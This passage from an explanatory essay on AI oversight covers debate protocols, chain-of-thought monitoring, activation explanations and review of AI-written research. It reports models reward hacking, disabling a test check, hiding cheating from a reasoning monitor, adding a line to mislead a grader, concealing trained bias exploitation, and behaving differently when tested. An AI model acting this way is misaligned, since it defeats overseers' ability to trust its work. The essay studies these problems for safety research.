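3. The claimant splits that half in two and states both new totals, the judge checks the addition, and the challenger picks again.
4. After ten rounds a single entry is left, and the judge reads it in the ledger.

| Round | The claimant's two figures | The challenger disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entries 1–512: $360,200; entries 513–1,024: $371,700 | 513–1,024 |
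| 2 | Entries 513–768: $188,300; entries 769–1,024: $183,400 | 513–768 |
| 3 | Entries 513–640: $95,100; entries 641–768: $93,200 | 513–640 |
| … | … | … |
| 10 | Entry 613: $1,040; entry 614: $560 | 613 |

The judge opens the ledger at entry 613 and finds $140. The claimant has overstated the total by $900 and loses.

The claimant would still have lost with different figures. Each pair has to add up to the figure in dispute, so the claimant can only choose how to divide the extra $900 between the two halves. If the claimant had told the truth, every figure would have been right and the challenger would have lost whichever halves it picked. The judge does ten additions and reads one entry. A ledger of about a million entries would take twenty rounds.

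The method depends on a competent challenger. If the challenger picks a half that is correct, the debate ends at a correct entry and the judge accepts a false total. If each pick has an independent 95% chance of being right, the challenger gets all ten rounds right in only about 60% of debates. If only one entry is wrong, a challenger that guesses has a one in 1,024 chance of reaching it, the same as if the judge picked an entry at random.

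The claim also has to divide so that if the whole is false, at least one part is false. A claim about a total divides this way, but "the agent did not cheat" doesn't if we simply cut the transcript in half. In the numerical repair transcript, the task requires six correct digits and the agent loosens the tolerance at step 130, but neither passage is cheating on its own. The claimant would have to include the relevant context in the claim about each part, for example by claiming that no edit in that part lets the tests accept less accurate results, and someone would have to think of that requirement first.

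Finally, the judge has to read and understand the last entry in the ledger itself, because a copy made by the claimant would prove nothing. Even then, the ledger only shows what the recorded payments add up to. If someone never recorded a payment, an honest claimant will win the debate with a total that is too low.

### What perfect debaters could settle

Irving and colleagues stated their general result in terms of computational complexity, which classifies problems by the time or memory they require. Their judge can do only a polynomial amount of work, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, the judge can answer questions in the class P. If one AI system proposes a solution and the judge checks it, they can handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. If two systems debate and both play perfectly, the judge can settle anything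 in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took.

Alice and Bob are recommending holiday destinations to a judge who can rank any two places. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob may reply with a better one. Because Bob can choose any destination, Alice can be sure of winning only if she starts with the best, even though the judge compares just two.

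Irving and colleagues also describe a larger problem like the ledger, in which the debaters dispute how many prime numbers there are below a huge limit, such as 10^100. Repeatedly halving the range takes about 330 rounds, after which the judge tests one number. But Alice has to know the exact count, and the best method they cite would take about 10^50 steps. Their theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call these arguments analogies and don't expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE.

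### A flaw that neither side can find

A challenger that knows the ledger's total is wrong can find the error by reading the entries. Other claims can pose the *obfuscated-arguments problem*, in which the challenger knows that something is wrong but has no feasible way to locate it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* shows how a debater can win with a false claim, using the example of a number that is the product of two very large primes. Alice claims that the number is prime. Bob can run a quick test that shows it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and RSA encryption relies on such factors being too hard to find. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains an actual factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false but has to guess which. After enough rounds, the judge almost certainly checks a number that isn't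 a factor, and Alice wins. Cross-examining her wouldn't help because she doesn't know the factors either.

This example is fairly harmless because the judge could run the quick test too. Long arguments in ordinary language are a bigger worry, and the problem arose on its own in debate experiments that Beth Barnes reported in 2020. Suppose an agent defends a false forecast with a thousand plausible steps, one of which is wrong. The challenger can only object that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest challenger could say the same about a sound argument. If the judge accepts such objections, a challenger can defeat any long argument, but if the judge insists on a specific step, the false forecast stands.

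### Writing out every step

One solution is to skip the gradual narrowing. In the simplest protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the claimant writes out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. The challenger examines all of them and names one that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

The honest side needs little more computation than it would take to work through the argument itself, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The opponent's extra power doesn't help, because every step is written down and the challenger can check each one. The judge's work hardly grows with the length of the argument. If a model drafts a contract in which one misplaced comma might cost millions, a person has to look at only a fixed number of sentences, whether the contract has ten pages or a thousand.

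Brown-Cohen and colleagues also have a version for steps on which people may disagree. Suppose the claimant model reviews the research on caffeine and learning, leaves out one study as badly flawed, and predicts that three quarters of people would agree. If the challenger objects, human raters look at the study, and the claimant wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

Tiny errors in such predictions could add up over a long argument, so the theorem requires that the conclusion shift by at most K times the largest shift in any one judgement. The number of human judgements grows with the square of K but not with the length of the argument. Even with K = 1, though, the constants in the published protocol require roughly 20 million judgements of the disputed step. Those constants were chosen for the proof, and a practical version would presumably use far fewer judgements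 and have a weaker guarantee.

The protocol also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately and that someone can write down the full argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that the version of an argument people can judge may be much too long for an AI system to produce, even if the version the system can judge is short. For a large code change, the claimant would have to document why every piece works.

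### Estimating instead of searching

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, goes back to splitting claims but gives the challenger an easier job. The claimant, now the prover, divides its claim into parts. The challenger, now the estimator, estimates how likely each part is to be true. The prover then picks a part and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. In the last round, human judgement shows how far off the estimate was. If the prover named the right direction, it earns more for a larger error, and the estimator loses the same amount.

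Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten parts. One part is false, but neither side knows which. The estimator gives each part a 90% chance of being true and the overall claim almost no chance. The prover can pick a part that is probably true and say that 90% is too low, but the error is only ten percentage points. If it splits that part in the same way, the next error is about one point. The prover therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw nobody can find, whereas simple halving would let it win.

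This also makes the task harder for honest provers. If a claim depends on ten parts all being true, and each independently has a 90% chance of being true, the claim has only a 35% chance. An estimator can therefore undermine a sound argument by adding a little doubt to each part. So the protocol works only for arguments that are *stable*. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. A smaller ρ is better. For a claim that needs all ten parts to be true, ρ is 10. If the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of a large number of studies do, ρ is only 4.

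The protocol tends to reject unstable arguments, even correct ones. Its guarantee against false claims does not depend on stability, and rejecting a correct argument is safer for an overseer than accepting a false claim. An honest prover must also be able to answer every part it introduces.

Under these conditions, the rewards favour a prover that answers almost all questions correctly, but this guarantee is about averages and doesn't ensure a correct verdict on any particular question. The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but constructs it using the true answers, which nobody would have in practice, so training would have to find the estimator some other way. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. Three of its authors found and fixed the error.

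### Claims that one error can overturn

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest protocol, which is simpler and gives a guarantee for each question. The claimant splits its claim into parts and states an answer for each. If the challenger shows that the claim is too sensitive to errors in its parts, the claimant loses. Otherwise, the challenger picks a part at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the claim, and never has to identify which part is false.

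Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion. If most of the 99 don't support it, at most 49 do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. A paper picked at random from the 66 has about a 26% chance of being one she is wrong about, and ten such picks have about a 95% chance of including at least one. If she claims only 50 of the 99, an error about a single paper could overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. In that case, the rules let him object that the claim is too fragile.

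With n levels of splitting, the chance of catching a false claim is at least 1 in ρⁿ. For the ledger total, both halves must be right in every round, so ρ is 2. Over ten levels the chance is 1 in 1,024, the same as for a challenger that guesses.

Li and colleagues prove that this is close to the best possible for any protocol that can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. For the ledger, their bound means that a verdict with a 90% chance of being right takes at least 820 look-ups by the judge and challenger combined. The ten-round debate saved the judge time, but it doesn't violate this bound, since the challenger had already read the ledger.

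| Protocol | What the challenger does | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated halving | Picks the false half each round | A challenger that can locate the error |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Checks every written step and names a wrong one | An argument short enough to write out in full |
| Prover-estimator debate | Estimates how likely each part is to be true | An argument that survives small errors in its parts |
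| Li and colleagues' protocol | Picks a part at random, or objects that the claim is too fragile | An argument that survives small errors in its parts |

Many claims that overseers care about are as fragile as the ledger total. "None of these 260 steps is a hack" is false if one step is. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* raises the possibility of having software check proofs of the mathematical parts and leaving the fuzzier parts to debate. The team with the coding agents could likewise use its script to find changed thresholds and have the debaters argue only about whether each change was justified.

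### Debates in which the judge sees the answer

Experiments have used much simpler debates than these. Experiments that hide a story from the judge mostly test whether debaters can find the right passage. In the *visible-answer setting*, the judge sees the task and the proposed answer but may be unable to assess them. This setting is closer to the problem the theory addresses.

Kenton and colleagues found little or no gain in this setting in 2024, but their models are now well out of date, so that result is best treated as historical. Their results for models that chose which answer to defend are more useful. Judges found a lone consultant equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. When the model faced an opponent, judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

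In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested newer models on 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2. A *proposer* solved the problem, a *critic* agreed or disagreed with the solution, and both argued their case. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, only the proposer argued. Neither model had to defend an answer it considered wrong, which makes the comparison fairer than in many earlier studies.

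The table shows the change in the judge's macro-F1, a score that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally so that a judge can't do well by approving everything. It also shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had done some checking of their own.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in score, in points | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
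| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to verify. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what it had heard. Since the two conditions held or failed together every time, the study can't show which matters more, and five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

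Most of the benefit came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. False approvals fell by 7 to 10 percentage points in the successful pairings. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not produce the same gain, so the extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the critic's benefit.

A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit. Judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who saw the whole debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Leaving out the later exchanges would therefore save money with little loss. But in theory those exchanges narrow the dispute to one step the judge can check, and here they contributed almost nothing.

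Before adopting a critic, a team could run the check this study suggests, which is to compare the critic's accuracy with that of the judge working alone on solutions the team knows to be right or wrong. Then someone should read a few dozen of the judge's explanations to see whether the judge tests the critic's objections or just repeats them.

### People and models as judges

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues had judges choose between two statements about an unfamiliar development in science or technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The judges then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single advocate, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

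Weaker models had mixed results. Among those that started without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, a drop that chance almost certainly doesn't explain.

After the debate, GPT-5.2 was still far more accurate than the people were, though the study's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, could suggest otherwise. The relevant facts were probably in its training data, which left debate less to add. The researchers had also arranged for about half of the people to hold a false belief about the general topic. The debate group started below 50% accuracy. Starting that low leaves more room to improve, and some improvement might happen even without debate. The percentages imply that this group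 had about 92 judges, too few to rule out that their final accuracy was no better than chance.

Accuracy improved when the researchers pooled the votes of small groups and weighted them by confidence. The pooled verdicts were correct 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. That is still much too low for an overseer who has to accept or reject important work. The statements were also simple factual claims, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people can follow a dispute through many steps.

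Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies something the judge lacks. This fits the proposer-critic study, where judges gained only from critics who could classify answers better than the judges could. Their suggestion also means that a result for one judge is poor evidence about another. A company that tests debate with human reviewers and then replaces them with a cheap model needs to test debate again with that model.

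### Training against a weaker judge

These studies used debaters that had not been trained for the task, while the theory is mostly about what training would reward. The closest experiment is by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts serve as the reward.) They trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In one version the judge read only the solution, and in the other it also read a critique from a critic rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong.

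Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers. The stability matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because someone without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

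In early runs of the debate without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won nearly every time by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words, and think that without a limit like this, training would probably teach debaters to exploit the judge. They also found that an even weaker judge was easier to exploit, but that letting the solver answer the critique made up for this. So rebuttals may help more in training than they did in Elasky and colleagues' tests.

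### The untested part of the theory

In all of these experiments, the judge read the complete answer along with some short arguments. None of them had debaters repeatedly divide a long claim until the judge examined a single piece, so they don't test the theory's main prediction that the judge's work can stay small while the answer grows far longer than the judge could read.

Nobody has yet shown that a trained estimator can give probabilities that a dishonest prover can't exploit. Nor has anyone shown that an honest debater with ordinary resources can beat a much more powerful liar, as the theorem for doubly-efficient debate predicts. We also don't know how stable the arguments for real pieces of work are. If most of them resemble the ledger, the newer protocols will reject many honest claimants or take nearly as much work as a full check.

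The ledger would make an easy first experiment. Researchers could plant one wrong entry, train a claimant and a challenger, and increase the length from a thousand entries to a million while the judge still reads only one. They could then try the same thing on transcripts with planted tolerance changes, with the claimant stating which test thresholds changed in each half. They should record how often the challenger picks the right half in each round, as well as who wins. If the challenger is right less than about 93% of the time per round, more than half of ten-round debates would lead the judge to the wrong place.

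## When nobody can read the original

The ledger debate ends with the judge reading an entry, but nobody can read a language model's internal computation that way. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called *activations*, which contain the results of its computation so far. Anyone with access to the model can record them, but a person can't tell what information they contain by looking through the numbers. So nobody can test a summary, a checker or a debater against examples that a person has read carefully.

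### An ice pack on the thermometer

Suppose an AI model runs a cold store for vaccines, which have to stay below 8°C. The overseer sees only one thermometer's readings, while the model also receives the cooling unit's power use and a record of each door opening. One night the cooling unit fails, and a worker tapes an ice pack to the thermometer to avoid trouble. The thermometer reads 4°C while the store warms to 15°C. The model can infer from the power use that the vaccines are warm. The overseer then asks the model whether the vaccines are cold.

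*Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of getting the model to answer such a question based on what it knows. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, described the problem in 2021 using a similar story about a diamond in a vault and a camera that a thief can fool.

The obvious approach, training the model on past nights and rewarding it when its answer matches the overseer's conclusion, could teach it either of two habits. It could learn to report the state of the vaccines, or to predict what the overseer will conclude from the thermometer. If the thermometer misled the overseer on five of 1,000 training nights, a model that reports the truth would match the overseer 995 times, and a model that predicts the overseer's conclusion would match all 1,000 times. Even if the overseer could remove those five nights, the two models would tie, so the data would not favour the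 honest one.

Planted errors help somewhat. The overseer could tape an ice pack to the thermometer on 50 nights, check the vaccines by hand, and reward the true answer. A model that repeats the thermometer would then do badly. But a model that predicts what the overseer believes, given everything the overseer knows, would still earn full reward, because the overseer knows about the ice packs. It would give the wrong answer only when someone tampers in a way the overseer hasn't thought of, such as changing the thermometer's software. Extra sensors have the same limitation, since they don't catch anything that makes all of them wrong at once.

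### Reasoning that the model writes down

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act or answer. This text is a report on the model's internal computation, written by the model being overseen. Overseers still have a reason to trust it more than the final answer, because on a hard task the model may need to write down intermediate results and read them back, and would do worse if it left them out.

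OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) gave early evidence of how much a model's written reasoning can reveal. While OpenAI was training a reasoning model on coding tasks, it had an older model, GPT-4o, check the transcripts for reward hacking. The reasoning model often stated its plans, with phrases like "Let's hack". A monitor that saw both the reasoning and the actions caught far more hacks than one that saw only the actions. At two points in training, the model discovered a hack that worked in nearly every task, and staff had to repair the tasks by hand.

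OpenAI tried using such a monitor in training, giving the model a lower reward whenever its reasoning set off an alert. The model solved more tasks honestly and cheated less often than before, but the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cases of cheating. In one of them, the model wrote several paragraphs about why a counter had the wrong value, then replaced the test's check with a command that does nothing.

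This experiment shows that the number of alerts can fall either because the model cheats less or because its reasoning is less candid, and an overseer who watches only the alerts can't tell which has happened. It doesn't show that the model had learned to hide its hacks from every kind of check, because the monitor read only the reasoning, and anyone who looked at the code change would have seen the disabled test. OpenAI recommended against putting strong training pressure on the reasoning, and suggested that a separate model could tidy it up if users had to see it.

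### OpenAI's accidental experiment

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had put some pressure on the reasoning by mistake. Its graders, the language models whose scores determine the reward, had been able to read the reasoning during part of the training of several released models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses OpenAI's evidence that this did little harm. (Redwood is a nonprofit that works on AI safety. It saw a draft of OpenAI's post, and OpenAI added information in response to its questions.)

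For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training runs. OpenAI argued that access to the reasoning made no measurable difference to the graders' scores. It also argued that a general measure of how well monitors can use the model's reasoning stayed about level during the affected training. The reviewer at Redwood mostly agreed, and estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused.

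The remaining concern is that the training suppressed rare statements. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in one out of every 1,000 affected runs, and the grader marked down only those. The penalty would apply to 15 training runs in a million. Neither of OpenAI's measurements would change, yet the model might learn to stop mentioning the wish. The reviewer guessed there was about a 3% chance that the training had suppressed something of this kind. Even then, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage, but overseers would lose early evidence that it had bad goals.

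OpenAI also graded reasoning on purpose in several experiments, and all but one affected more samples than were affected for any of the released models. The properties it examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, didn't change much, but they may respond to pressure at a different rate than rare admissions do. The reviewer wanted to calculate how much pressure would be too much but couldn't, partly because the total amount of training is a commercial secret.

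Anthropic has had similar accidents. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, one technical error exposed about 8% of the reasoning to the reward calculation and affected three models before anyone noticed.

A ban on grading the reasoning may not be enough. The review of OpenAI's post points out that training on final answers can also change the reasoning, and that new models learn partly from older models' outputs, including the flaws in them.

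Models may also come to need written reasoning less. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful to monitors than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had earlier tested how well models could control the properties of their own reasoning, and concluded that this ability was unlikely to be a major risk for the time being. The two findings are compatible because a model that does more of its thinking internally doesn't have to disguise what it writes.

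### Scoring an explanation by what it predicts

The alternative is to test an explanation against the activations themselves. People can't read them, but software can measure them exactly, so the test doesn't have to depend on anyone's opinion of the explanation.

Suppose someone proposes that a single neuron, one of the small units that make up the network, responds to dates. A second model receives this explanation and some new texts, and predicts where in the texts the neuron will be active. Software then compares the predictions with the recorded activity, so the explanation's score depends on how well it predicts that activity, not on how well it is written.

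Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, extended this idea to a model's whole activation at one point in a text. Their method works as follows:

1. Software runs the model on a text and records its activation at one token, usually about two thirds of the way through the network's layers.
2. A copy of the model, the *verbalizer*, receives the activation but not the text, and writes an explanation of fewer than 500 tokens.
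3. Another copy, the *reconstructor*, receives only the explanation and tries to reproduce the activation.
4. Software measures the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction.
5. Training rewards the verbalizer for explanations that lead to a small distance, and adjusts the reconstructor to be more accurate.

As Anthropic explains in its plain-language account, nobody knows what an activation encodes, so there is no answer key, and the reconstruction serves as a substitute.

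The score compares the method with a lazy guess:

share explained = 1 − (average error of the reconstruction) ÷ (average error of always guessing the mean activation)

If always guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.50 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the share explained is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 70%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on text summaries written by another Claude model, which brought the share explained to 30–40%. Further training raised it to 60–80%.

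One of their cases resembles the thermometer story. Claude Opus 4.6 had to do a sum whose answer is 491, using a tool the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool disagreed. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before it saw the tool's result, and a separate method that traces influences inside the network supported this. The user got the right answer but would not have learned that the tool was broken.

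In another case, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros in a program. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True". The explanations described this as a way to mislead whoever graded the work, but the model wrote nothing about misleading anyone.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 believed it was taking a test. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if the explanation of any of those tokens referred to a test. On ordinary internal coding work, this happened in 2 of 50 transcripts, or 4%. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in writing. Because 5% is barely above the 4% background rate, the count of ten is not strong evidence by itself. A more convincing result is that when they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more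 realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same on every one, in line with what they expected.

### A secret that the researchers had planted

There is no answer key for a model's real beliefs, so the closest thing to a test of detection power is to give a model a secret and see whether an auditor finds it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained on documents about a fictional study. The study described 52 supposed biases in the models that score AI answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training had taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide this.

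An AI agent acting as the auditor could use the explanation tool to discover that the model knew it was exploiting biases in the scoring, even without access to the training data. In a typical successful run, the auditor started with an odd recipe, and the explanations of the activations behind it referred to known biases of reward models. With an older tool, which breaks activations into a fixed list of features, the auditor found individual biases, such as the one for chocolate, but did not reliably find the reason behind them.

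The test was easier than a real audit in one respect. The researchers took activations from just before the middle of the network, because earlier work had located the relevant knowledge there. When they trained the tool on a later layer, its explanations mentioned particular biases but never mentioned reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model for an unknown secret wouldn't know which layer to choose.

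### What a high score leaves unproven

An explanation can score well and still contain false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the input text, which they could verify, and found that a substantial share were false. That share stayed roughly flat while the reconstruction score improved. The errors were usually near misses, such as naming a particular historical chronicle when the text was about Korean historical records in general. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. They therefore trust broad themes more than details, and put more weight on claims that recur at neighbouring tokens.

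Omissions are a greater worry for an overseer. A score of 70% leaves 30% of the variation unexplained, and the important fact may be in that 30%. Even an explanation that scores 99% could omit it, because the score weights information by how much it changes the activation's numbers, not by how much it matters to the overseer. In the cold store, the activation might encode the thermometer's reading, the time, the language of the question and, faintly, the fact that the vaccines are warm. An explanation that left out only the fact about the vaccines could lose very little of its score.

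The verbalizer and the reconstructor could also develop a private code, in which odd word choices carry information that a human reader doesn't see. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores dropped only slightly, which is good evidence against a code in these systems. They think much longer training would probably produce one.

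The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it may also work something out itself and attribute it to the model under study. A high score doesn't rule this out, nor does it show that the model uses the information. Researchers have to intervene to show that. In one experiment, the system prompt hinted that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 gave even numbers to a user who had asked for odd ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation so that even numbers brought a penalty, converted the edit back into activations and added these to the model's own. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The behaviour itself was fragile, though, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

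Explaining each activation takes about 500 tokens, which makes the method impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. Many agents' transcripts are longer, so the overseer must again rely on a sample. If 1% of a transcript's activations are revealing, a sample of fifty random tokens has only about a 40% chance of including one. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the explanations showed less suspicion of a test than the model's own writing did. Sampling was only part of the reason, because explanations of activations right next to the written suspicion did not mention it either.

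### Which evidence may not last

In *Loss of Oversight*, a report UK AISI published in May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues examine how long overseers can rely on each kind of evidence. They interviewed 25 experts and identified more than twenty ways the evidence could get worse.

| Source of evidence | What it offers now | How it may degrade |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Reveals harm that is obvious from the action itself | Models recognise tests and behave differently in them |
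| Written reasoning | Often reveals intentions, including plans to reward hack | Training pressure, or new designs that reason internally instead of in text |
| Internal activity | Simple detectors already work for some uses | A model's concepts may shift during training, and the more advanced tools are immature |
| Memory | Models store notes and send messages as readable text | Models may store memories as numbers, or keep changing their own weights between sessions |
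| Training for honesty | Models may confess to faults | The honesty may not carry over from training to real use |

These are mostly informed judgements about the future, and the experts disagreed about some of the largest risks, including whether models that reason internally will replace today's. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the report, says that existing techniques largely work on current systems, but that some of the loss could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely measure the properties their oversight depends on. A team that relies on written reasoning should therefore measure, for each new model, how much worse its monitor does when the reasoning is removed and how much the model can do without writing anything down.

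The report also advises developers to keep their most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training, so that these remain an independent check. A monitor kept in reserve is of little use if it misses the same things as the monitor a company trains against.

In a personal note on the report, Taylor thinks that researchers today can usually find a hidden goal if the model is aware of it, but that goals or triggers the model is unaware of are much harder to catch. This especially affects the natural-language tools, since they may depend on the model's ability to put its own states into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the same possibility and don't know how much it matters.

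Anthropic increasingly uses tools that turn a model's internal activity into text. According to Lindsey's statement of December 2026, some of the monitors that the company runs on its models in everyday use now depend on these tools, but they aren't reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Lindsey also says that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding neural networks and towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

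For now, an explanation is probably most useful as a lead to check against other evidence. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the explanations suggested that the model had inferred early on that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led staff to suspect the training data, which they could read for themselves, and there they found foreign-language questions translated into English but paired with untranslated answers. Likewise, if an explanation from the cold store referred to a warm room, the overseer could send someone to check the vaccines without first deciding how far to trust the explanation.

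## Signing off research and code produced by AI

People can read a research paper or a code change, unlike a neural network's activations. But whoever approves the work usually sees only the finished version, without the experiments the author dropped or the individual answers behind each average.

Suppose an AI agent submits a paper about a training method that is meant to make a language model more honest. According to the paper, false answers on a test of 500 questions fell from 12% to 4%. The figures are correct, since the old model gave 60 false answers and the new one gave 20. But the old model answered every question, while the new one declined to answer 300. It was wrong on 20 of the 200 questions it did answer, or 10%, so most of the improvement came from answering less. (These figures are invented too.)

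The paper doesn't mention the refusals, so a reviewer can see them only by opening the raw answers. The reviewer then has to decide whether a model that refuses more often is more honest.

### Why errors could survive review

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI, 2026) examines a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Each generation of agents helps establish whether the next one is safe. This work produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not *scheming*, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal.

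They assume that the agents doing the research aren't scheming either, and argue that the assessment could still be badly wrong:

1. Nobody can measure safety directly, because that would mean putting the model where it could do serious harm and watching what it does. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much these reveal.
2. Such judgements have no clear criteria for success, and people get them wrong in systematic ways.
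3. Agents trained on people's verdicts learn to produce work that people approve of. The mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers don't notice.
4. Agents also make mistakes that no human researcher would make, so reviewers may not look for them. Later agents may use arguments that people can't follow at all.
5. Agents share training data and often the same weights, so their mistakes are likely to coincide. They also produce more papers, which leaves less time to review each one.
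6. In most fields, later work exposes earlier mistakes. In this one, a mistake may come to light only after a developer has deployed a dangerous model.

### Ten papers with one assumption

The fifth premise matters even if every paper is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a model isn't scheming but all depend on the same theory of how models behave.

Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming. Ten papers each describe a test that would catch a scheming model half the time and never flag one that isn't scheming. If the tests miss independently, a scheming model would pass all ten only once in 1,024 tries, so when the model passes them all, the reviewer's estimate falls to about 0.1%.

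Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case none of the tests would expose anything. The probability that a scheming model passes all ten is then

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.101

and the reviewer's estimate should be 0.101 ÷ (0.101 + 1), or about 9%. That is roughly 90 times the first estimate. A hundred more papers based on the same theory would leave it at about 9%, whereas one good test of the theory could change it a lot.

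Bowkis and colleagues, including Geoffrey Irving, who helped to invent debate, think that existing debate protocols don't solve this problem, because those protocols combine the parts of a claim as if they formed a deductive argument. They suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and scoring these by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People would have less to check, but if the original conclusions share a mistake, the condensed studies could score well by preserving it.

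### Testing the premises

The first premise seems right for the worst outcomes, since nobody would run that experiment. The second has weaker support. Bowkis and colleagues rely mainly on the history of science, including the nineteenth-century belief that light travels through an invisible "aether". Such examples show that whole fields can be wrong for decades, but not how often reviewers of alignment research are wrong.

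There is better evidence that experts disagree about research. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked scientists to rate individual criticisms from peer reviews. Two scientists rating the same criticism agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct, but only 60% on how significant it was. This disagreement doesn't show that reviewers err systematically, and if their mistakes are mostly random, adding reviewers will help.

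The third premise has some experimental support. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model against a weaker judge, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. The judge was a language model, and people may be harder to fool or may be fooled by different things.

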